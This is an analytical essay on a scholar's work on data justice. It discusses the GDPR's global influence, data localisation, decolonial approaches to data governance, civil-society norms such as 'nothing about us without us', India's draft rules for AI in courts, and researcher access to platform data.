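The *Brussels Effect* is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for how the EU's market size and regulatory power spread its rules beyond its borders. For data, it works partly through trade. Companies may send personal data to another country without further safeguards if the European Commission has declared that country's data protection adequate. A government that wants this status has a good reason to copy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. In the special issue, Patricia Boshe and Carolina Goberna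 describe African and Latin American countries that used the GDPR as a blueprint, and Verónica Mery describes the EU's role in advising Chile.

De Souza and colleagues write that Europe imposes these rules, since many countries cannot risk losing trade with it. The pressure is real, but their own evidence shows that governments still had some choice. Rwanda, South Africa and Nigeria added requirements to keep data in the country, and the African Union's 2014 Malabo Convention protects the rights of local communities as well as individuals.

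The editors also praise the African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework for its emphasis on self-determination. According to TILT, the Global Data Justice project's work appears in that framework. Africans can evidently use ideas developed at a Dutch university with EU funding, so a rule's foreign origin is a poor test of whether it is colonial. A better test would be whether a government could have refused it.

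The editors expected the AI Act, then a draft, to spread in the same way. They worried that other countries would copy its gaps, and that European companies would sell abroad what they could not sell at home. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying most duties for high-risk systems, which were originally due in August 2026.

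This criticism is in some tension with the 2022 study, in which de Souza and Taylor urged the EU to lead on international standards for assessing how AI affects rights. The two positions are compatible if the EU restricts its own exporters and leaves other countries to write their own laws. Human rights organisations had asked for such a restriction, a ban on exporting systems that the Act prohibits in Europe.

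The editors take a similar view of the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, days after a White House executive order on AI and a G7 code of conduct. They see powerful states competing to lead AI regulation, and they warn of a "Washington or Bletchley Park effect" that would also spread those states' values. So far the comparison with Brussels is weak. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration, including Kenya, Nigeria and India, committed to little more than further talks, and signing gave them no market access. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. At Warwick, de Souza has returned to the question of who sets the rules and proposed new global norms on data.

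### Does the GDPR serve markets more than rights?

The editors call the GDPR an important framework for privacy but claim that it mainly promotes market interests. As evidence, they say that Article 22 allows automated decisions about services with limited protections. But Article 22 starts by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

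A bank that wants to refuse loans by algorithm alone therefore needs one of three grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. In December 2023, three months before the paper appeared, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle and applied it to a German agency's credit scores in cases where lenders draw heavily on them.

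The exceptions still leave businesses a lot of room, since so many services depend on contracts and consent. Article 22 also doesn't apply if an employee has a genuine say in the decision, which outsiders can rarely verify.

The editors' other evidence is weaker. They say that Articles 44 to 50 encourage data transfers to other countries, but these articles set conditions for transfers, and the Court has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States. Article 1 would have been better evidence, because it lists the protection of fundamental rights as an aim but forbids using that protection as a reason to restrict the movement of personal data within the EU.

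The GDPR is both a market law and a rights law, and the articles the editors cite do not show that the market comes first. In the 2022 study, de Souza and his co-authors were more positive about the GDPR, saying that, unlike the draft AI Act, it treats people as affected by technology and not just as consumers.

### Keeping data in the country

Localisation laws require companies to store or process data within a country's borders. Kenya's act, for instance, lets the government require certain categories of personal data to be processed locally on grounds of strategic interest. The editors argue that localisation can counter colonial control "where equitably enforced", because it limits how freely multinational companies can move data across borders and profit from it.

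A strong counterexample in the 2022 study is Russia, which requires companies to process data about its citizens on servers in the country and to report to the government. Lopez Solano and colleagues observe that this gives the state control over information. A dissident in Moscow may be safer if her messages are on a server in Dublin. In the special issue, Kushang Mishra similarly argues that the Indian government's claim to data as a national asset can oppress marginalised groups.

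Much therefore depends on what "equitably enforced" means. At a minimum, a country would need courts that can refuse the police access to the data and a regulator that does not answer to a minister. The editors do not set out such conditions.

Even in a country that meets them, localisation changes where the data is but not necessarily who profits from it. An American company can build a data centre in Nairobi and keep the earnings. The data centre would also need local water and electricity, which is what worried the protesters in Chile and Uruguay.

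### Three proposals

The editors' proposal to *dismantle hegemonic structures* targets the arrangements through which powerful states, donors and companies set terms for the rest of the world. They discuss constitutions at length, because a constitution can limit such power or entrench it. Mery sees promise in a draft constitution for Chile that protected Indigenous peoples' right to preserve and pass on their knowledge, but voters rejected the draft in September 2022. In *Constitutionalism as a Way to Decolonize Global Data Law Development*, Mittal (2024) compares the history of constitutions and biometrics in India and South Africa. She warns that if states alone negotiate a global data law, they may ignore differences in power within their own borders.

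In summarising Mittal's paper, the editors say that two-thirds of the articles in India's constitution came about without real Indian involvement. This is misleading, because an Indian Constituent Assembly debated and adopted the whole text, although it took much of the wording from a 1935 act of the British Parliament. India's Supreme Court later used this partly colonial text to recognise a fundamental right to privacy.

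The court nevertheless upheld Aadhaar, and a 2019 amendment opened the system to private companies. The World Bank has since worked with India's identity authority to take the technology to other countries. The editors rightly treat this as exporting a system of control, but India built that system, so a hegemonic structure need not be Western. They concede that local systems can have colonial features of their own.

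*Pluriversality* means that many ways of knowing exist side by side and none is the universal standard. Several of the papers apply the idea to regulation. Edmund Terem uses Ubuntu, an African philosophy of relationships between people, to argue for care and dignity in data businesses. Preeti Raghunath wants global governance to start from individuals and communities instead of states and companies. Hana Mesquita, Marina Garrote and Rafael Zanatta argue that the drafters of Brazil's AI bill neglected Brazilian social theory and the inequality it describes.

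The most practical example is Nanjala Nyabola's Kiswahili Digital Rights Project, which translates key terms from English so that East Africans can argue for their rights in a language they use. Justice Adda does something similar with Indian statutes.

Pluriversality is harder to apply when norms conflict, for instance if a village wants to keep health records that one villager wants to delete. The editors suggest that it may help to distinguish norms from before and after colonial rule. However, a norm's age is a poor guide to its fairness, as India's *khap panchayats* show. It would be more useful to ask, as de Souza's book does, whether people can choose a forum and speak in it.

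The last proposal is to *decentre data and technology*, an idea the editors take from Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas. Researchers would begin with an injustice and work out what part technology plays in it. The editors cite research on toxic electronic waste in Ghana, where projects to clean up the visible damage do not address its colonial background. In the special issue, an author who publishes as diane traces data back to the land its production depends on. Sebastián Lehuedé, who studied astronomy data in Chile with activists from the Lickan Antay people, wants researchers to examine their own power over the people they study.

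Decentring technology is probably the easiest of the three proposals to act on, and it would have helped in the Kenyan case. A person who labels violent texts for two dollars an hour needs better pay, a union and access to a psychologist, and Kenya could provide for all three in its labour law.

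## Work at Warwick since 2025

In January 2025 de Souza joined Warwick's Centre for Interdisciplinary Methodologies as Assistant Professor in AI and Society. He teaches on four modules, which cover digital health and human rights, big data research, interdisciplinary research and the platform economy. His Warwick page lists current projects on digital public infrastructure, AI governance, and law and design, which he has worked on since he founded Justice Adda.

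*Digital public infrastructure* is a set of digital systems, coordinated by a state, that many services can share. Samdub (2025), in *Digital Public Infrastructure at a Turning Point*, writes that a coalition of funders, policymakers and technology organisations has made one model dominant, which combines digital identity, payments and data exchange. In India, for example, a welfare office can identify a claimant through Aadhaar and send money to the bank account linked to her number. India promoted the idea when it chaired the G20 in 2023, though Deshmukh and Diepeveen (2025), in *Digital Public Infrastructure*, consider both its definition and its achievements uncertain. The subject brings together de Souza's older interests, because a claimant whose fingerprints the scanner cannot read has a data problem and also needs someone to complain to and a way to get her money.

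### Data as a commodity

His main article since the move, *Rebooting the global consensus* (de Souza and Taylor, 2025), is about who can set limits on what companies and governments do with data. It starts from the observation that states often govern one another's conduct by establishing norms, or shared standards of acceptable behaviour.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how this usually happens. *Norm entrepreneurs*, people or groups who try to establish a new standard, persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, others join to avoid looking like outlaws, and eventually hardly anyone disputes the standard. It can take a long time. Campaigners against the slave trade were already organising in the 1780s, and the League of Nations adopted its Slavery Convention in 1926.

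De Souza and Taylor oppose what they call an international neoliberal consensus on the commodification of data, under which companies can collect data, trade it and build products from it. An example from outside their article is the DNA testing company 23andMe, which filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The genetic data of about 15 million customers became one of the assets for sale. Customers could delete their own records, but their siblings, who share about half their DNA, had no say.

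Against this view, de Souza and Taylor stress data's connections to bodies, land, community and labour. Their subtitle refers to the "inalienability of digital bodies". Something is inalienable if its holder cannot sell it or give it away, like a vote. De Souza gives examples of such connections in an introduction written with Jef Ausloos, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam. In *The Many Faces of Data Access*, Ausloos and de Souza (2025) cite experts on Indigenous data sovereignty who regard data as living and as part of what makes someone a person. They also mention workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who produce data for low pay without social protection, and cite the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that people who use data-driven systems enter into relationships that companies can exploit.

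De Souza and Taylor find a rival norm among civil society organisations, "nothing about us without us", a phrase best known as a slogan of the disability rights movement. Applied to data, it means that the people represented in a dataset have a right to give or refuse permission, which they exercise through democratic representation. The group decides together about data that affects all its members, rather than each person ticking a consent box.

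Permission and inalienability are hard to reconcile. If a people's health records are as inalienable as a vote, the people should not be able to sell them, even by unanimous decision. The law on organs suggests a solution, since most countries let a living person donate a kidney but not sell one. A community could likewise let a hospital use its records for research but not sell them.

### From red lines to permission

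The idea began in a stricter form. In *Socializing Data Value* (2021), a short text for a workshop, De Souza and Aaron Martin, a colleague on the Tilburg project, considered whether data needed *peremptory norms*. These are rules of international law, such as the bans on genocide, torture and apartheid, that no state may break under any circumstances. De Souza and Martin asked participants what they would put off-limits in the digital world, which community could agree on such norms, how anyone would enforce them, and what the first steps would be.

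By November 2023 de Souza and Taylor were calling for "global red lines" for data. They modelled these on the outlawing of slavery and apartheid and the unfinished effort to outlaw environmental crimes. De Souza presented the proposal at a discussion held by Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data. Hollis reports in *Robust norms* that the proposal covered both illegitimate processes and illegitimate effects. The examples of processes were Pegasus, spyware that governments have used against journalists and activists, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The effects included "administrative violence" that governments carry out at scale through digital systems.

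The 2025 norm, "Nothing about us without us", makes an act depend on the agreement of the people affected, whereas a red line forbids it even if they agree, just as nobody can validly consent to slavery. Both would forbid using Pegasus against journalists, because no journalist would agree to have spyware on her phone. They can differ on a welfare algorithm that an elected council approves and that then wrongly cuts off a small, outvoted minority. That minority needs a red line as well as a vote, so the newer norm probably cannot entirely replace the older proposal for red lines.

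Participants in the 2023 discussion broadly agreed that some data practices should be outlawed, but they questioned whether rights were the best way to frame the problem. One reason for doubt, as the 23andMe case shows, is that data protection rights mostly belong to individuals, so a customer can exercise hers in a way that exposes her brother. Collective permission is better suited to this kind of harm.

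But it raises the question of who speaks for the group. Māori organisations could negotiate with New Zealand's statistics office because they already existed and had members. People whose photographs a company has copied from the web have no such organisation, and many of them don't know they are in the database. Even an established body may represent some of its members badly, as the all-male councils in de Souza's research on India did. A lot therefore depends on what "democratic" means in the norm.

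The other objection was that data practices are harming people now, while the law changes slowly. One of the speakers, Jojo Mehta, represented the campaign to make *ecocide*, the severe and either widespread or long-term destruction of ecosystems, an international crime. The Swedish prime minister Olof Palme used the word at a United Nations conference in 1972, but Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa did not formally propose adding the crime to the statute of the International Criminal Court until September 2024. A data norm that took that long would be of little use to people whose data is held today.

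In their 2025 article, de Souza and Taylor partly answer this objection by describing norm-making that is already under way. On their account, civil society organisations do not have to wait for a treaty before asserting that communities may refuse.

### Who enforces a norm without a state?

De Souza and Taylor question the assumption that only states make norms. Civil society organisations lack the sanctions and courts that a government may face if it breaks an international norm. Even so, De Souza and Taylor argue that the work of these organisations is comparable to formal norm-making in scale and scope, though very different in structure and strategies, and that scholars should take it just as seriously. They also analyse how the new norm is building the political power, relationships and resources needed to govern technology at scale. They think that excluding civil society from the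 definition of a norm-maker makes this power harder to recognise.

This is a good argument against ignoring civil society, but a movement can match a treaty in scale and still have much less force. Its force seems to depend on whether a company or researcher needs its cooperation. In 2017, the San of South Africa published a code of research ethics that requires researchers to seek approval from San representatives before they begin. A geneticist who needs saliva samples has a strong reason to comply, but a company that copies photographs of San people from the web can ignore the code, and only a regulator or a court is likely to stop it.

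The history of the slogan supports both sides. Disability activists used it for years without formal power, and they took part in negotiating the United Nations disability convention of 2006. Article 4 obliges governments to consult disabled people through their representative organisations, which is close to what de Souza and Taylor want for data. The activists were norm entrepreneurs in the full sense, but they needed states to turn the slogan into an obligation, and many governments still consult poorly.

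### Rules for AI in Indian courts

Shortly before he moved to Warwick, de Souza wrote *AI and the Indian Judiciary: The Need for a Rights-based Approach* for the Hindu Centre, a policy institute connected to The Hindu newspaper. In a rights-based approach, one generally starts with what a litigant can demand, such as a human judge and reasons for the decision, and then works out which software is compatible with those demands. The doubts about rights from the 2023 discussion matter less here, because a litigant is an identifiable person appearing before a judge.

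Indian courts have since begun to write their own rules. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala barred the state's district judges from using AI to reach findings or decide cases. On 5 June 2026 the Supreme Court published draft regulations for the country's courts and invited comments. The Court had already dealt with advocates who cited cases that did not exist and set aside orders that relied on invented material.

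According to Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R's *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations* (2026), the draft would let courts use AI, with human oversight, to list cases, transcribe hearings, translate documents, do legal research and help litigants find court services, but AI could not decide a case alone. The draft would also ban software that scores a defendant's risk of fleeing or reoffending, rates the credibility of the parties or assesses whether someone should get bail. That would rule out the kind of tool de Souza used as his warning example in 2018.

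Most of these bans are what a lawyer concerned with rights would ask for. Regulation 16 is harder to defend. It creates a presumption in favour of "responsible AI adoption", so a court has to look for opportunities to use AI and record its reasons if it refuses. Mrudula and Harikrishnan object that this puts the burden on the cautious judge instead of the people promoting the system. Translation is a permitted use, but one wrong verb in a witness statement can decide a case. Suppose a magistrate in Goa distrusts a program that translates Konkani testimony into English. She must explain in writing why she refuses to use it, even though nobody has had to show that it translates Konkani well.

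The critics also point out that the draft lists explainability as a principle but does not make it a right of litigants. They want public institutions to build the systems because they fear that courts will come to depend on private suppliers. The draft provides for experts and vendors but gives no meaningful institutional role to bar associations, civil society or the communities affected. By the standard of "nothing about us without us", this is a serious gap, since a public consultation lets these groups comment once but gives them no continuing say.

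The Northlines, a regional newspaper, is more favourable, calling the draft positive but cautious, with human oversight at its centre. The case for having rules soon is good, since court staff and lawyers already use AI. UNDP's *AI For Justice* (2026), a report on India's courts, describes experimental or "shadow" use of AI and calls for rights-based safeguards. In a 2024 UNESCO survey that Mrudula and Harikrishnan cite, 44 percent of judges who responded used tools such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9 percent had received any training or information about AI. The Supreme Court could keep its list of bans and drop the presumption, and courts could still choose any permitted use.

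### Opening platforms to researchers

De Souza and Ausloos wrote the introduction to their collection of eight chapters, which grew out of a workshop in Amsterdam in March 2023. About 30 people took part, and the organisers paid for participants to travel from five continents. The book is the last volume in the Institute of Network Cultures' Theory on Demand series and is free to download. Its title page is dated 2025, but the publisher announced it in April 2026. Cambridge University Press had previously listed it as *Critical Perspectives on Data Access for Research*, with eleven chapters, and a bookshop gave its publication date as 30 September 2025, but that edition will not appear.

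Researchers have long complained that technology companies will not let them see how their platforms work. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Ausloos and de Souza sympathise with such measures but dispute that more access is always beneficial. They ask what the access is for, who has the skills to use it, and which research it encourages.

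They call their main worry the *academic data gaze*, adapting a term from the sociologist David Beer. They mean scholars' growing habit of treating digital data as the main source of valid evidence, even though someone always produces data for a purpose. Twitter, for example, influenced the research agenda through a technical decision about access. Researchers studied it more than any other social media platform because it gave them relatively open access to its data, and the media scholars Jean Burgess and Axel Bruns found that many of them drew conclusions from substantially biased samples.

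The artist and researcher Mimi Ọnụọha approaches the same problem by studying data that nobody collects. Police forces gather huge amounts of data but record little about their own brutality. People who suffer sexual harassment may decide that reporting it would do them more harm than good. Being absent from a dataset protects some vulnerable groups. Better access to existing data would not fill these gaps.

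Ausloos and de Souza are also wary of the number of new laws, which they compare to a denial-of-service attack, where a computer system receives so many requests that it stops working. A small organisation that wants to investigate a platform must first work out which of several EU laws applies, while the platform has a legal department to do this. Many of the new rules also serve the EU's internal market and do little for researchers in Africa, a problem Paul Esselaar examines in his chapter.

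Some of the introduction's examples are about a different kind of access. The editors describe how Israel cut phone and internet services in Gaza for 34 hours in October 2023, and people there appealed to Elon Musk to connect them through his Starlink satellites. They are right that it is dangerous for millions of people to depend on one man's generosity. But those people needed a working connection, which no rule on researchers' access to platform data could have provided.

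The editors also overstate their case when they say that the academic data gaze "does not tolerate alternative means of knowledge production". Their own book includes such alternatives: Frank Kwaku Agyei and colleagues write about the difficulty of collecting data on pastoralists in Ghana, and André Ramiro and colleagues describe their attempts to get information about state surveillance in Brazil. Universities evidently leave some room for such work, even if it attracts less money than big data.

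Researchers' access to platform data under Article 40 is in tension with the norm in de Souza's article with Taylor that people represented in a dataset may refuse permission. The data includes information about users who never agreed to the study, and under the norm they should be able to refuse. That seems right for a study of teenagers' mental health, where a youth organisation could help set the terms. But it would be a mistake for a study of a network that organises harassment, because the harassers would refuse. The norm therefore needs an exception for research that holds people or institutions to account, and someone independent to decide when the exception applies.

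### Global data law

De Souza visited the University of Hong Kong from 12 May to 1 June 2026. On 21 May he was due to give a talk there on *global data law*, a field that includes data protection, data sharing, digital trade and AI regulation. According to the university's announcement, *A Data Justice Perspective of Global Data Law* (2026), he planned to compare proposals from international organisations, companies, the United States, China and the EU, and then offer his own, based on data justice.

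According to the announcement, the "frictions" within models of data law are hard to bring out once people start to call the models global. On data localisation, for example, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally forbids its members from requiring companies to keep their computing facilities in the country, whereas Kenya's law allows similar requirements for some personal data. A single global rule would have to override one of these choices, and countries with little bargaining power would probably have to give way.
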